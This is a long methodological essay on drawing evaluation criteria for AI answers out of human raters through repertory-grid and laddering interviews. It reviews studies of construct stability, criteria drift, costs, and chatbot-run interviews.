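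Berg recounts in *Evaluation of Perceived Spatial Audio Quality* that the series began with 18 listeners. They heard speech, music and environmental sounds through a surround system, some as full five-channel recordings and some mixed down to fewer channels. They described the similarities and differences in their own words and rated the sounds on the resulting constructs. The researchers reduced the list of constructs by classifying the wording, which separated descriptions of the sound from expressions of liking, and by clustering constructs with similar ratings.

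*Identification of Quality Attributes of Spatial Audio by Repertory Grid Technique* (2006) arrived at attributes that matched those from other studies well. It also showed that an attribute has to specify which part of the sound it refers to. "Wide" could describe a single instrument or the whole room. Words about AI answers have the same problem, since "confident" could describe one claim about a deadline or the tone of the entire reply.

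Nineteen new listeners then rated a set of sounds on the finished scales. On every scale, the ratings separated at least one sound from the rest by more than chance. They would have been mostly noise if each listener had understood the scale differently. Some scales worked less well than others, and Berg singles out "naturalness" as one that people probably interpreted in different ways. Yet listeners often used the words "natural" and "artificial", as Berg and Rumsey report, so how often a word comes up is evidently a poor guide to whether people mean the same thing by it.

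A third experiment made the task harder by using sounds that differed less. Berg and Rumsey recorded two pieces of music in a hall with five different microphone techniques. They elicited constructs again first, in case the new recordings brought out something the old list lacked, and ended up with 13 scales. Listeners rated the width of the sound source, the width of the room and their own preference separately. The ratings showed real differences between the recordings on all 13 scales, but the listeners seemed to be using about three underlying dimensions: width, distance from the source, and the feeling of being present in the hall.

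These experiments are good evidence that strangers can use scales that began as somebody else's private constructs, but weaker evidence that elicitation made the scales better. A scale passes if listeners can tell even one sound from the others, and scales that the researchers had written themselves might have passed too. The people in the first two experiments were also experienced listeners, who presumably already shared a good deal of vocabulary.

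The test would be easy to repeat with AI answers. A developer could give the merged constructs to raters who took no part in the interviews, have them rate a new set of answers, and drop or reword any scale on which the raters can't agree how to order the answers.

### From 266 constructs to an 18-item questionnaire

The other case is closer to chatbots, but it is dated. It concerns Siri and Alexa around 2019, when a conversation with a voice assistant mostly consisted of one question and one answer.

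For the 2019 grid study, 21 people put the same nine questions to Siri, to Alexa and to a member of the research team. The questions ranged from "How are you today?" to the square root of a three-digit number. The researchers had started with 24 people but left out three who had trouble filling in the grid on their own. The coders sorted the 266 constructs into eight themes and a small leftover group:

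| Theme | Constructs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 72 | Opinionated / non-judgmental |
| Interpersonal connection | 48 | Real / fake |
| Linguistic content | 41 | Colloquial / formal |
| Performance and capabilities | 27 | Hesitating / decisive |
| Conversational interactivity | 24 | Two-way / one-way |
| Identity and role | 21 | To help / to serve |
| Vocal qualities | 17 | Enthusiasm / monotonous |
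| Adjustments the user has to make | 13 | Patience / impatience |
| Other | 3 | Fair / unreasonable |

The participants rated all three speakers, but with only three columns in a grid, even unrelated constructs will often correlate strongly. The researchers sensibly used the ratings only to interpret the constructs and to see which pole people associated with the human. Every comparison also included the human, which made the contrast between human and machine hard to miss and gave differences between assistants less chance to come up.

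Doyle, Clark and Cowan (2021), in *What Do We See in Them?*, wanted a measure of how people see a voice assistant as a conversation partner. They combined the constructs from the interviews with word pairs from 44 existing questionnaires and screened them. Then 356 people rated the assistant they used most on the 51 remaining pairs. In *The Partner Modelling Questionnaire*, Doyle, Gessinger and colleagues (2023) tested the resulting questionnaire on further samples and shortened it again.

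| Stage | Word pairs |
|---|---|
| Different pairs from the 21 interviews | 246 |
| After adding 155 pairs from questionnaires | 401 |
| After one researcher removed duplicates and vague or irrelevant pairs | 127 |
| After two experts reviewed the rest | 51 |
| After the analysis of 356 people's ratings | 23 |
| After the 2023 tests | 18 |

Principal component analysis of the 356 people's ratings produced three dimensions: competence and dependability, human-likeness, and flexibility. Together they accounted for only 49% of the variation, even though the list had been cut to 23 pairs.

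The first follow-up used the answers of 117 people from the earlier research. The 23 pairs didn't fit the three dimensions well enough, so the researchers removed five. In a new sample of 254 people, the 18-pair version fitted better than the longer one but still narrowly missed some of the usual thresholds.

The flexibility scale remained weak. It has only three items, and its Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to a scale's items go together, was 0.58 in the first sample and 0.47 in the second. Researchers usually hope for at least 0.7. In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025) got 0.53 when people filled in the questionnaire before a task with a speaking agent and 0.76 when they filled it in afterward. People may answer more consistently when they have a particular agent in mind.

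Their experiment does show that the questionnaire can detect the effect of a design choice. Half of the agents said "uh" and "um", and their competence ratings held steady during the task, while those of the fluent agents fell. The flexibility scale showed no clear difference, but it is so unreliable that it could easily have missed a small one.

The pairs that the researchers removed in 2023 included "honest / misleading" and "authentic / fake", and by the standards of questionnaire design they had good reasons. In the 2021 analysis, "honest" was associated with competence but also, to a lesser degree, with inflexibility, so it didn't fit one dimension cleanly. They also thought it was less relevant to competence as a conversation partner than the other items were. But people had complained about fakeness in the original interviews, and honesty is one of the criteria a developer would least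 want to lose when judging AI answers. Choosing items by these statistics favors those whose ratings vary together, and ratings on an important criterion may well vary independently of the rest.

One of the surviving pairs is "reliable / uncertain". A rater who notices that an answer admits doubt might well mark it as less reliable. The renter wanted the admission so she would know what to check, but the questionnaire doesn't let her count it in the answer's favor.

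## Whether elicited dimensions are stable and guide real choices

The renter's three constructs came out of one conversation on one day. Before a developer builds anything on them, it needs to answer four questions:

1. Would she name the same constructs in a second interview?
2. Would she rate the same answers the same way?
3. Would other people take her words to mean what she meant?
4. Does she choose answers by the constructs she named?

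The answer can be yes to one of these questions and no to another. A rater might give the same ratings for "admits what it does not know" every week and still always pick the shortest answer. Researchers have mostly studied ratings, and their participants judged acquaintances, pupils or photographs, so the figures are only a rough guide to how consistently raters would judge AI answers.

### Repeating the interview

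In 1951 Hunt had students fill two different lists of roles with people they knew. According to Yorke's review of the early repeat studies, about 70% of the constructs they produced were common to both lists. Ten years later Fjeld and Landfield retested students after two weeks. Yorke reports a correlation of nearly 0.80 between the constructs students gave on the two occasions, even if they had compared different people. Yorke also reports 83% agreement in how the students sorted 15 acquaintances on 15 constructs, but this measures the consistency of their ratings, not of the constructs they named.

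If raters of AI answers are like Hunt's students, someone who names ten constructs for one set of answers would name about seven of them again for a comparable set. She may simply have forgotten the other three. The interviewer can check by showing her the first list at the end of the second interview and asking which constructs she would still use.

Yorke measured the stability of ratings by comparing each change with the largest change possible. On a five-point scale, for example, a 2 can move by at most three points. He added up the changes, divided by the largest possible total and subtracted the result from 1. When 14 science teachers repeated their ratings by mail about four days later, their scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.81, with a median of 0.75. Random ratings spread evenly over a five-point scale would score 0.5, so these scores are less impressive than they look.

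In a small comparison, teachers' ratings were more stable for pupils they knew (median 0.87) than for particular lessons they remembered (0.83) or general teaching situations (0.81). AI answers are specific and a rater can reread them, which should help. But vague impressions of character may be less stable. Bannister and Mair found that the relationships between people's rankings were much more stable over six weeks for common objects judged on physical attributes (0.93) than for 15 photographs of people judged on personal attributes (0.56). Judging whether an answer is "condescending" is probably more like judging a face than judging the size of an object.

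Group averages can hide a lot of individual instability. Yorke mentions a widely quoted reliability of 0.95, which Sperlinger obtained after an average of 7.7 months. That figure reflects how close people placed themselves to others they knew, averaged over the whole group. For the 18 individuals who completed both grids, the average correlation was 0.57, and four had correlations between −0.06 and 0.18. Similarly, a developer that averaged its raters' responses could see steady criteria even if many raters were changing their minds.

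Low figures can be misleading too. One teacher seems to have read one of 11 scales backward the second time. This lowered Yorke's measure only from 0.89 to 0.84, but it lowered a measure based on the correlations between constructs from 0.96 to 0.50. Looking at the ratings before deciding that a rater is unreliable can help catch such mistakes.

### Stable patterns and stable words

The most impressive long-term result concerns how a person's constructs relate to each other. Smith (2000), in *The Reliability and Validity of Structural Measures Derived from Repertory Grids*, interviewed 20 primary school teachers three times over 12 months. The average "coefficient of convergence" over the year was 0.77. To calculate it, a researcher measures how closely each pair of constructs is related in each of two grids, then correlates the two sets of results. Two broader measures were also fairly stable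 over the year. The overall strength of the links between a teacher's constructs correlated at 0.87, and the share of variation explained by the first principal component correlated at 0.73. Feixas, Moliner and colleagues (1992) also studied measures of this kind in *The stability of structural measures derived from repertory grids*.

The coefficient compares how two constructs relate in one grid with how the same two relate in another, so it can be calculated only when both grids contain matching constructs. These results therefore don't show whether the teachers would have chosen the same words again.

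Even the ratings can change without affecting the coefficient. Suppose the renter changes her mind about heater answers A and D and swaps their ratings. She now thinks that D says what to do first and A lists everything. The swap changes all three rows in the same way, so the correlations between them stay the same and the coefficient is a perfect 1.

Yorke describes a psychotherapy group whose members rated one another five times over a year. Their opinions of one another changed markedly, but the relationships between their constructs showed no significant change. A company that updates its chatbot may want the same combination, with raters changing their view of the chatbot while still meaning the same thing by "condescending".

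Yorke puts typical stability at about 0.60 across the studies he reviewed, which used many different measures. He considers one grid too little to support any conclusion. For AI outputs, a developer could ask each rater to rescore a few answers a week later without seeing their old ratings. This would take a few minutes and show which constructs to leave out.

### Own constructs against provided ones

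People often use their own constructs more decisively than other people's. In 1962, Cromwell and Caldwell collected six constructs from each of 44 students, then had them rate acquaintances on these and on six from other students. The students gave more extreme ratings on their own constructs. But in 1970, Warr and Coffman had 31 students rate 12 people on 12 constructs of their own and 12 that the researchers had carefully chosen, and the ratings on both sets were almost equally extreme. Elicitation may therefore have an advantage only when the alternative is a carelessly chosen list.

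Extreme ratings don't prove that a construct means much to the rater, either. One of Yorke's teachers gave the most extreme ratings in the sample, seemingly to finish quickly, and his ratings were also the least stable at the end of the year.

In a study of 53 people, Gathercole and colleagues found more consistency with provided constructs than with elicited ones. But they gave provided constructs to psychiatric patients and elicited constructs from everyone else, so either the constructs or the people could explain the difference.

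A more useful test is whether someone's words help another person predict their judgments. Adams-Webber tested this in *Differentiation and Sociality in Terms of Elicited and Provided Constructs* (1998). Thirty students who hadn't met before interacted briefly in pairs. Each then guessed their partner's self-ratings on the partner's own constructs and on a provided set. The guesses were more accurate on the partner's own constructs (p < 0.005).

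This is promising for AI evaluation because a human or model grader also has to predict someone's judgments from a few of their words. But people may rate themselves near the pole they admire on constructs they care about, which would make their ratings easy to guess. The guesses were better for people with less differentiated constructs (ones that tend to go together), which fits this explanation. Having people rate AI answers instead of themselves would largely avoid the problem. Two raters could name constructs, talk for a few minutes and then predict each other's ratings of new answers.

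### What a short label leaves out

Yorke used the grid to study new science teachers and came to have serious doubts about the method. His main objection is that short labels are "inadequate to bear the load of meaning" people want to convey. In one small study, he asked 29 college lecturers how likely people with one quality were to have another. For 24 of them, "conscientious" had no clear connection with the other good qualities. For the other five, a conscientious person was less likely to have qualities such as intelligence or creativity, as if the word meant "hardworking but dull". The lecturers could therefore all have called someone conscientious and still disagreed about what that person was like. This may be one reason the coders in the voice assistant and work performance studies sometimes sorted the same construct differently.

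Yorke's second objection is that a construct's meaning shifts with the element it is applied to. "Short" may be praise for a recipe and a complaint about a condolence letter, but a grid has only one scale for "short" and doesn't show the change. He cites Osgood and colleagues, who found such shifts with rating scales in 1957. He also cites a student teacher in Pope's research who said an element could go in one place from one viewpoint and somewhere else from another. Yorke thinks this radically undermines the grid as a research instrument.

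Bell, Vince and Costigan (2002), in *Which vary more in repertory grid data*, found that elements contributed more than constructs to the variation in ratings in many of the grids they examined, whether the constructs were elicited or provided. This suggests that a developer should choose the AI answers used as elements at least as carefully as it words the constructs, though the finding doesn't show that the constructs' meanings shift.

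Bannister defended the grid by arguing that the person using a label has to supply the construct behind it, whoever wrote the label. On this view, the label's source shouldn't matter if it is in that person's own language and about something important to them. Yorke accepts that the person supplies the construct, but asks how a researcher would know that the label meets those conditions. Bannister and Mair also pointed out that Kelly expected people to change, so a good method should detect predictable change as well as predictable stability. That seems right, but it makes the theory hard to test unless the researcher says beforehand what should change.

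Yorke returned to the subject in a 1989 article, and Adams-Webber responded in the same journal. Adams-Webber's 1998 experiment at least partly answers the objection about labels, because near-strangers learned something from the students' constructs, though the students had also interacted first.

Yorke still prefers elicited constructs to provided ones, with some qualifications, because the conversation lets the researcher find out what the words mean. His objections apply to using the labels apart from the interview. For AI outputs, the researcher can record each construct with the rater's explanation, an example answer for each pole, and the requests it applies to. "Admits what it does not know" would then be recorded with answer A, the stock warning that didn't count, and the renter's remark about knowing what to check.

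### Reasons and choices

A construct can be stable and clear but unrelated to what a rater picks. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People tended to choose the pair farthest to the right, but nobody gave its position as the reason. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behavior much as an outsider would, by thinking of a plausible cause.

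In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported experiments on "choice blindness" in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained why. In some trials, the researchers secretly swapped the photographs before people gave their explanation. People missed most of the swaps, and some justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

A rater could similarly prefer whichever AI answer came first and then justify the preference by saying that the answer "admits what it does not know". Still, people choosing between identical stockings have no real reason to report, and a choice between two strangers' faces has no consequences. The renter has lost a deposit before, so she may understand her own reasons better. The only way to know is to compare her constructs with her choices.

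Constructs may fit choices she has already made only by luck, so checking that fit is not enough. In the heater example, "admits what it does not know" seemed irrelevant to how good she thought the answers were, since its correlation with her overall ratings is just 0.10. The correlation for "says what to do first" is 0.82. Adding the two rows together raises the correlation to 0.91, so admitting doubt may matter to her after all, once an answer gives her a first step. But the increase may also be luck. If a researcher can choose the weights, adding any row of numbers will make the fit at least as good, even if the numbers are meaningless.

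The researcher therefore needs to predict choices that played no part in setting the weights. Suppose she chooses between 60 pairs of answers. The researcher uses 40 pairs to estimate the weights and holds back the other 20. The formula is the one for reward models, with her constructs in place of a single score:

P(A over B) = σ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃)

Each d is A's rating minus B's on one construct, and each w is that construct's weight in her choices. For instance, heater answer B is rated one point below A on saying what to do first and two points above A on admitting doubt. If those two constructs each have a weight of 1 and the third has a weight of 0, the sum for B over A is −1 + 2 = 1, and the model predicts a 73% chance that she chooses B.

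The researcher then makes the same predictions with other dimensions:

| Dimensions | What it would mean if her own constructs did better |
|---|---|
| Her constructs, with the ratings shuffled among the answers | Her constructs contain some information about her choices |
| Another rater's constructs | They tell us something about her in particular |
| A provided list of the same length | The interview was worth something beyond the designer's list |

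Her constructs might easily predict her choices better than the shuffled ones but worse than the provided list. She would then have described her preferences truthfully, but a developer who only wanted to predict her choices wouldn't have needed the interview.

Someone other than the participant should rate the answers on her constructs, because once she likes an answer she may rate it highly on everything. The researcher should also vary the order of the answers and include length in every version of the model, since otherwise a construct might seem to predict choices that only reflect a preference for short answers. Twenty held-back choices from one person are far too few. If the model gets 70% of them right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 90%. With 30 raters and 600 held-back choices, the margin shrinks to about four points either way, or somewhat more because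 each person's choices resemble one another.

The two scores that explained most of the audio listeners' preferences weren't tested in this way, because they described the same sounds used in the analysis.

Even accurate predictions wouldn't prove that she chooses answers because they admit doubt, since those answers might also be better in other ways. Comparing edited copies of the same answer can help rule this out. Landlord answers B and E, for example, differ only in whether the AI admits doubt about the deadline. If she keeps choosing the version with the admission over many such pairs, without the interviewer mentioning doubt, the admission itself must be affecting her choice.

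### Criteria that change during grading

These tests assume that raters have criteria before they see the answers. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), people seemed to work out their criteria as they judged outputs. Nine professionals who used language models in real products tried a tool called EvalGen. Their task was to evaluate how well a model picked out the names of people, companies and other things in 100 tweets, though one participant changed the task to judging the tweets' sentiment. GPT-4 suggested criteria, which participants could edit. They then marked outputs good or bad, and EvalGen looked for automatic checks that agreed with their marks.

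Five of the nine wanted new criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first required every item the model picked out to be a proper noun. After seeing outputs with varying numbers of proper nouns, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Another began to wonder whether an item taken from a hashtag was acceptable if the model removed the hashtag symbol, and said "it's hard to know until you see it."

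People need criteria to grade outputs, but they have to grade outputs to find out what their criteria are. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Participants who chose criteria before grading any outputs regretted it, and one thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 outputs first.

The study also supports Yorke's complaint about short labels. All the participants had a criterion against hashtags. One meant that the model shouldn't pick out "Nike" from "#Nike" at all, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol and so suited only the second. When asked whether the finished checks matched their grades, participants gave answers from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale. The main reason for low confidence was that people were still unsure of their own criteria.

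One participant twice marked an output as bad, despite not believing it was, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Someone like this would do well on a test of reliability, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the person's criteria were stable.

The sessions lasted 75 minutes at most, so the study can't show whether criteria settle with more practice. Shankar and colleagues doubt that they do, because participants adapted their criteria to the particular outputs they saw, and new outputs keep coming. They compare this with courts, where new cases keep testing the standard. Their argument is reasonable but needs evidence from people who grade for days or weeks. GPT-4 also wrote most of the first criteria, and people may revise a machine's suggestions more readily than constructs they named themselves.

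A later study suggests that criteria don't always drift. In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) gave 15 practitioners six tasks each. For each task, participants wrote criteria for an AI judge and could revise them after seeing its verdicts. They ran 131 evaluations over the 90 tasks. If every task got at least one evaluation, at least 49 got only one, so people often stopped after the first try.

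When they did make changes, they sometimes made a criterion more specific or more general, but they also switched to a different AI judge or changed their own judgments. Changes to their own judgments are a reason for caution, because a person can come to agree with an AI judge by giving in to it. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend showing people varied tasks so that their criteria don't become too specific.

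If every rater has a fixed standard, drift is a measurement error, and the developer should clarify the instructions, average several ratings and perhaps drop the raters who waver most. But if people form their standards by comparing things, as Kelly's theory implies, the early grades are less trustworthy than later ones, and the developer should want to know about the change.

The results from Yorke's teachers give the second view a little support. Their median stability rose from 0.75 at the start of their first year to 0.81 at the end, perhaps because experience had made their ideas about teaching more settled. But they may just have become used to filling in grids.

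A standard formed through comparison isn't necessarily a good one, though. The two participants who went from "all" to "most" may have realized that their rule was too strict, or they may have become used to the model's mistakes. A developer wouldn't want a rubric to change because people got used to mistakes, since that would lower the standard to whatever the current model does.

An experiment could help distinguish these possibilities. Two groups would grade the same 60 answers, one starting with the best and the other with the worst. Everyone would then write down their final criteria and regrade their first ten answers without seeing the old grades. If the two groups ended up with similar criteria, they would probably have learned something about the answers. If the group that started with the worst answers remained more lenient, it would have adapted to what it saw first. If the second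 grades differed from the first in no particular direction, most of the drift would be noise.

Until someone has done this with the kind of answers a developer cares about, the safest course is to have raters grade a varied set, including some answers much better than the current model's, before anyone finalizes the criteria. Raters should then regrade the early answers, because their criteria may have changed along the way.

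## What elicitation costs and how far interviews can be automated

Second interviews, regraded answers and held-back choices add to the cost of an already slow method. A developer pays for the rater's and interviewer's time, the coding that merges many people's constructs into one list, and the later ratings on that list. Simpler ways of asking and automated interviewers can reduce these costs, but they can also change which criteria people name.

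### How long an interview takes and how many to do

*Repertory Grids in Market Research* (Goffin, 1994) reports 65 grid interviews on what hospital engineers wanted from the companies that supply and support their medical equipment. Goffin planned about an hour for each interview. A typical engineer produced ten constructs and rated ten products on each. The interview he describes in full took 90 minutes, including interruptions for phone calls, and produced 11 constructs. These figures work out to six to eight minutes per construct, including the ratings.

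The engineers already knew the products, but a rater has to read the AI answers first. Six 300-word answers take about eight minutes to read, and most people will look back at them. A reasonable guess for ten constructs seems to be an hour and a quarter per rater. Laddering all ten isn't feasible, since Reynolds and Gutman's respondents needed 60 to 75 minutes for two or three ladders.

Estimates of how many people to interview vary. In *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis*, Wutich, Beresford and Bernard (2024) reviewed research on qualitative studies in general and concluded that new themes stop appearing after nine interviews. The usual rule of thumb for repertory grids is 15 to 25 people.

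*Gridsampler* (Heckmann and Burk, 2017) offers a simulation instead. The researcher enters how many constructs people usually give and how likely each category is to come up, and the program simulates many interviews. In an example from the program's guide, 20 interviews have a 75% chance of covering every category, and 40 are almost certain to.

The answer depends mostly on how rare a criterion the developer is willing to miss. If a share p of raters would name it, the chance that none of n raters does is (1 − p)ⁿ:

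| Share of raters who would name the criterion | Missed by 9 interviews | By 20 | By 30 | By 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8% | 0.3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 39% | 12% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 63% | 36% | 21% | 5% |
| 2% | 83% | 67% | 55% | 30% |

Nine or ten interviews are plenty to find a criterion that half of all raters use, which is probably why each of Baum's groups of ten found all 13 properties, but they are far too few to find a minority's concerns. Waiting until interviews stop producing anything new doesn't solve this, because there is an 86% chance that three interviews in a row won't turn up a criterion that 5% of raters use. If the developer suspects that, say, blind users or tenants with poor English have criteria of their own, interviewing ten of them is much cheaper than interviewing hundreds of people at random.

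### Thirty interviews or 6,200 choices

Thirty interviews will probably catch any criterion that a tenth of raters would mention. The budget below uses $12 an hour for raters, the rate Jacobsen, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys*, paid online participants in the United States ($3 for an estimated 15 minutes). The $40 an hour for interviewers and coders is an assumption, as are the times for coding and later rating.

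| Task | Assumptions | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' time in interviews | 15 minutes of reading and a 60-minute interview each | 37.5 | $450 |
| Interviewer's time | The interview plus 30 minutes of preparation and notes each | 45 | $1,800 |
| Coding | 300 constructs, two coders, two minutes per construct, then five hours together on disagreements | 30 | $1,200 |
| Later rating | Each rater scores 20 new answers on 12 merged scales in 45 minutes | 22.5 | $270 |
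| Total | | 135 | $3,720 |

Raters' pay makes up less than a fifth of the total cost. Most of the money goes to the people who ask the questions and sort the replies.

Choosing between two 300-word answers takes about three minutes if raters read both and spend half a minute deciding. At $12 an hour, each choice costs 60 cents, so the developer could buy 6,200 choices for the price of the elicitation study. It could train on those choices directly, but it would still have to test whether the criteria from the 30 interviews are useful.

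The comparison changes if the raters are lawyers at $150 an hour. The elicitation study then costs $12,000, a little over three times as much, but each choice costs $7.50, more than 12 times as much, so $12,000 buys only 1,600 choices. Interviews make the most financial sense when raters' time is scarce and each choice takes several minutes.

### Cheaper ways to ask

In 1997 the marketing researchers Jan-Benedict Steenkamp and Hans van Trijp compared the repertory grid with free listing, in which people look at the products and name whatever seems relevant. Free listing produced more attributes in less time, and people liked it better. The two methods produced largely the same basic categories. The researchers therefore preferred free listing, except for studies that need concrete attributes. A higher proportion of the attributes from free listing were abstract. Rubrics may well be such an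 exception, since graders need signs they can check.

Brandt and Shook (2005), in *Attribute Elicitation*, repeated the design with 210 visitors to a farmers' market in Idaho. Each person looked at 12 brands of either toilet paper or paper towels and used one of three methods. Free listing took an average of 120 seconds for toilet paper and 134 for paper towels, while the grid took 235 and 306. Free listers also felt better able to express their opinions.

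With either method, the average person named about four attributes of toilet paper. But they weren't the same attributes:

| Attribute of toilet paper | Free listing (37 people) | Grid (34 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 28 | 6 |
| Rolls per package | 10 | 0 |
| Fragrance | 8 | 0 |
| Size of roll | 8 | 24 |
| Color | 6 | 15 |
| Texture | 5 | 12 |
| Decorations or prints | 1 | 12 |

Brandt and Shook conclude that the methods gather much of the same information, but this seems to overstate the overlap. Across all the attributes, the numbers of mentions from free listing and the grid correlated at only 0.42 for toilet paper and 0.46 for paper towels. The grid correlated much more strongly (0.80 and 0.82) with the third method, in which people repeatedly split the products into two piles. Like the grid, that method makes people compare products, while free listing doesn't.

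People presumably know that they care about price before they reach the table, and notice the printed flowers when they put one roll beside another. But Brandt and Shook warn that shoppers may name a pattern only because it stands out, even if it doesn't matter to them. Accuracy in AI answers could be like price, in that people want it but can't see it by comparing three answers, and tone could be like the flowers. If so, each method would miss criteria that the other finds.

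The cheapest way to get both is to start each interview with two minutes of free listing and then use triads. After ten interviews, the developer can count the constructs that came only from triads and check whether they help predict the raters' choices. If they don't, the developer can drop triads from the remaining interviews.

Other comparisons suggest that the choice of method sometimes matters little. *A comparison of five elicitation techniques for elicitation of attributes* found that results for vegetable oil were quite robust across techniques. In food science, the main alternative to grids is free-choice profiling, in which people list their own words for the products and then score every product on each word, usually without triads. Procrustes analysis can merge the scores, as it does with grids. In 1989, McEwan and colleagues tried both approaches on chocolate and got very similar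 maps of which chocolates were alike.

So a developer who only wants to know which outputs people see as similar can probably skip the triads. But the example of Joe and Mary's cereals showed that people can produce matching maps from quite different criteria, so a map alone isn't enough for writing a rubric. Nobody seems to have compared these methods on AI outputs.

Triads are most useful when people don't understand the direct question. In his first, unstructured interviews, Goffin asked engineers which aspects of "product support" mattered most, and they often asked him what he meant by it. Any explanation would have influenced their answers. Asking people to compare three machines avoided this problem. The question "What makes an AI answer safe?" is likely to cause the same problem.

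A good interviewer also learns things that the triads alone wouldn't reveal. One engineer complained that no manufacturer provided decent material for training nurses, and gave all ten products the worst possible rating for it. Comparing the products couldn't have revealed this, because they didn't differ; it came up because he was talking to someone about his job. When engineers made empty distinctions, such as saying that two machines had different uses, Goffin asked how that affected their work. An automated interviewer would have to ask such follow-up questions too.

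### Interviews by chatbot

Replacing the interviewer with a language model would cut almost $1,800 from the budget, but some of that would have to be spent on checks. If a person still does ten of the 30 interviews for comparison and spends 20 minutes reading each of the other transcripts, the saving falls to about $930, or a quarter of the total budget. Automation is more worthwhile in larger studies and when people are hard to schedule. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering*, Gheyi and Albuquerque (2026) collected 66 submissions from two sets of short interviews in three days by sending out links. In a study ten times the size of the one budgeted here, the next bottleneck would be coding, which would cost $12,000.

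Jacobsen and colleagues tested how a chatbot should follow up on what people tell it. Sixty-four people discussed stress caused by technology with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Each person got one of four kinds of follow-up question:

- Descriptive questions asked what the person was doing, thinking or feeling at the time.
- Idiographic questions asked for a particular recent example.
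- Clarifying questions asked what the person meant by a word or phrase.
- Explanatory questions asked why.

The researchers scored 1,287 replies. Requests for an example worked best overall, and "why" questions did worst. Replies to "why" questions were less relevant than replies to idiographic or clarifying questions, and less specific and less clear than replies to descriptive or idiographic questions. People also found "why" questions repetitive, rating their repetitiveness 6.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.6 for clarifying questions.

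This counts against automated laddering, though the comparison may be somewhat unfair. People asked "why" questions sent 404 replies and people asked for examples sent 228, and the researchers scored each reply separately. Someone who has already given a good reason may have little to add the fifth time they are asked why. For AI outputs, it makes sense to alternate the two kinds of question, asking the renter why an admission of doubt matters and then when she last needed one.

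Participants mostly liked the chatbot. Thirty-eight preferred it to ordinary open-ended survey questions, 10 preferred the questions, and the rest had no preference. But 15 complained that it repeated itself, and one said it could "really limit feedback" by asking about situations that didn't apply. The study had no group that answered ordinary open-ended questions, so we can't tell whether the chatbot got better answers than a text box would have.

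Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues (2024), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, compared a model with human interviewers, though on a tiny scale. Students gave five interviews about politics to GPT-4 and six to fellow students, who had just had a ten-minute lesson in interviewing. The AI interviews averaged 22 minutes and the human ones 16. Research assistants then counted how often each interviewer broke the guidelines. The averages were similar, at 72 violations per AI interview and 64 per human one, but the mistakes were different:

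| Type of mistake | Share made by the AI | Share made by humans |
|---|---|---|
| Not restating the answer to check it | 6% | 94% |
| Not following up on a surprising or unclear answer | 88% | 12% |
| Judging an answer, usually with praise | 67% | 33% |
| Suggesting what the person might say | 25% | 75% |

The last row is encouraging, because suggestions do the most damage in elicitation. The second row is worrying, because an interviewer should ask about a word like "drollness". The model had followed up well in the researchers' own trials, and they suspect that small changes to its instructions made it worse at this. Developers should therefore repeat their tests after every change to the prompt.

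*LadderTeam* (Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell, 2026) automates laddering itself, with newer models. The system starts from a vague comment about a software screen, such as "something feels off". One model asks the questions and sorts what the person says into types such as attribute, consequence and value. After each reply, ordinary code checks whether the chain is complete or going in circles. A second model scores each question and reply, and can tell the first model which tactic to try next.

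The respondents in the main test were two scripts, one reluctant and one terse. Both got stuck if the interviewer asked a generic question that didn't build on their last reply. Of 216 interviews, 99.1% converged, meaning they reached an ending the system accepted, but only 81.0% reached the ending in the script. So in at least 39 interviews the system accepted the wrong ending, typically because it mistook a halfway answer for the final one. It reached the scripted ending less often with the terse script (75.9%) than with the reluctant one (86.1%), and raters typing on their phones are likely to be terse.

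A developer who looked only at the rate of completed ladders would have missed this problem. With real people, the developer would also have no script to check the ending against. Aithal and colleagues tried the system on one human and seven simulated people before the main test, so there is little evidence yet of how it would do with real raters.

### Whose words end up in the record

A model that interviews raters can unintentionally reintroduce provided criteria. Suppose the renter says that an answer "talks down to me", and the model asks whether she would like a more empathetic tone. She says yes because that's close enough, and the model records "empathetic" as her criterion. But she wanted the answer to stop explaining what a deposit is. An answer that sympathized at length with her situation would score well on the recorded criterion and annoy her even more.

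Even careful restating can do this. In an example from Wuttke and colleagues, a respondent praised Western democracy as less corrupt than democracy in other countries and mentioned a recent Russian election. The AI's summary contrasted it with "less transparent elections elsewhere". Corruption and lack of transparency are different complaints, and the model introduced the second.

Human interviewers also reword what people say. When an engineer talked about how much work some machines gave his department, Goffin wrote down "Amount of Periodic Maintenance Necessary". But if one model conducts 30 interviews, its rewording could give them all the same vocabulary. If it turns "patronizing", "preachy" and "fake" into "tone", coders will agree almost perfectly on how to sort the constructs and new categories will soon stop appearing, both of which would look like signs of a good study.

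A system's design can also limit what people say from the start of the interview. *LadderTeam* opens with a compulsory multiple-choice question in which the model offers four interpretations of the person's comment. It stores the choice as the "confirmed concern" and steers the conversation back whenever it strays. The system recorded no drift in 216 interviews, but if none of the four options is right, it keeps the interview on the wrong concern. What *LadderTeam* calls a "value" is also a design requirement that programmers can implement, rather than a personal reason as in ordinary laddering. Jacobsen and colleagues gave their chatbot a summary of research on technology stress to draw on for its questions, which may have made it more likely to ask about causes that researchers already knew.

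The most important safeguard is to keep a full transcript of the conversation. Gheyi and Albuquerque received AI-written summaries that participants chose to submit, and they don't treat these as transcripts. Nobody can tell from a summary alone whether "empathetic" was the rater's word, but a simple program can search a transcript to find who first used each word of a construct and flag the words that came from the interviewer. The model should also quote the rater when it checks its understanding, and ask for the opposite pole without suggesting one.

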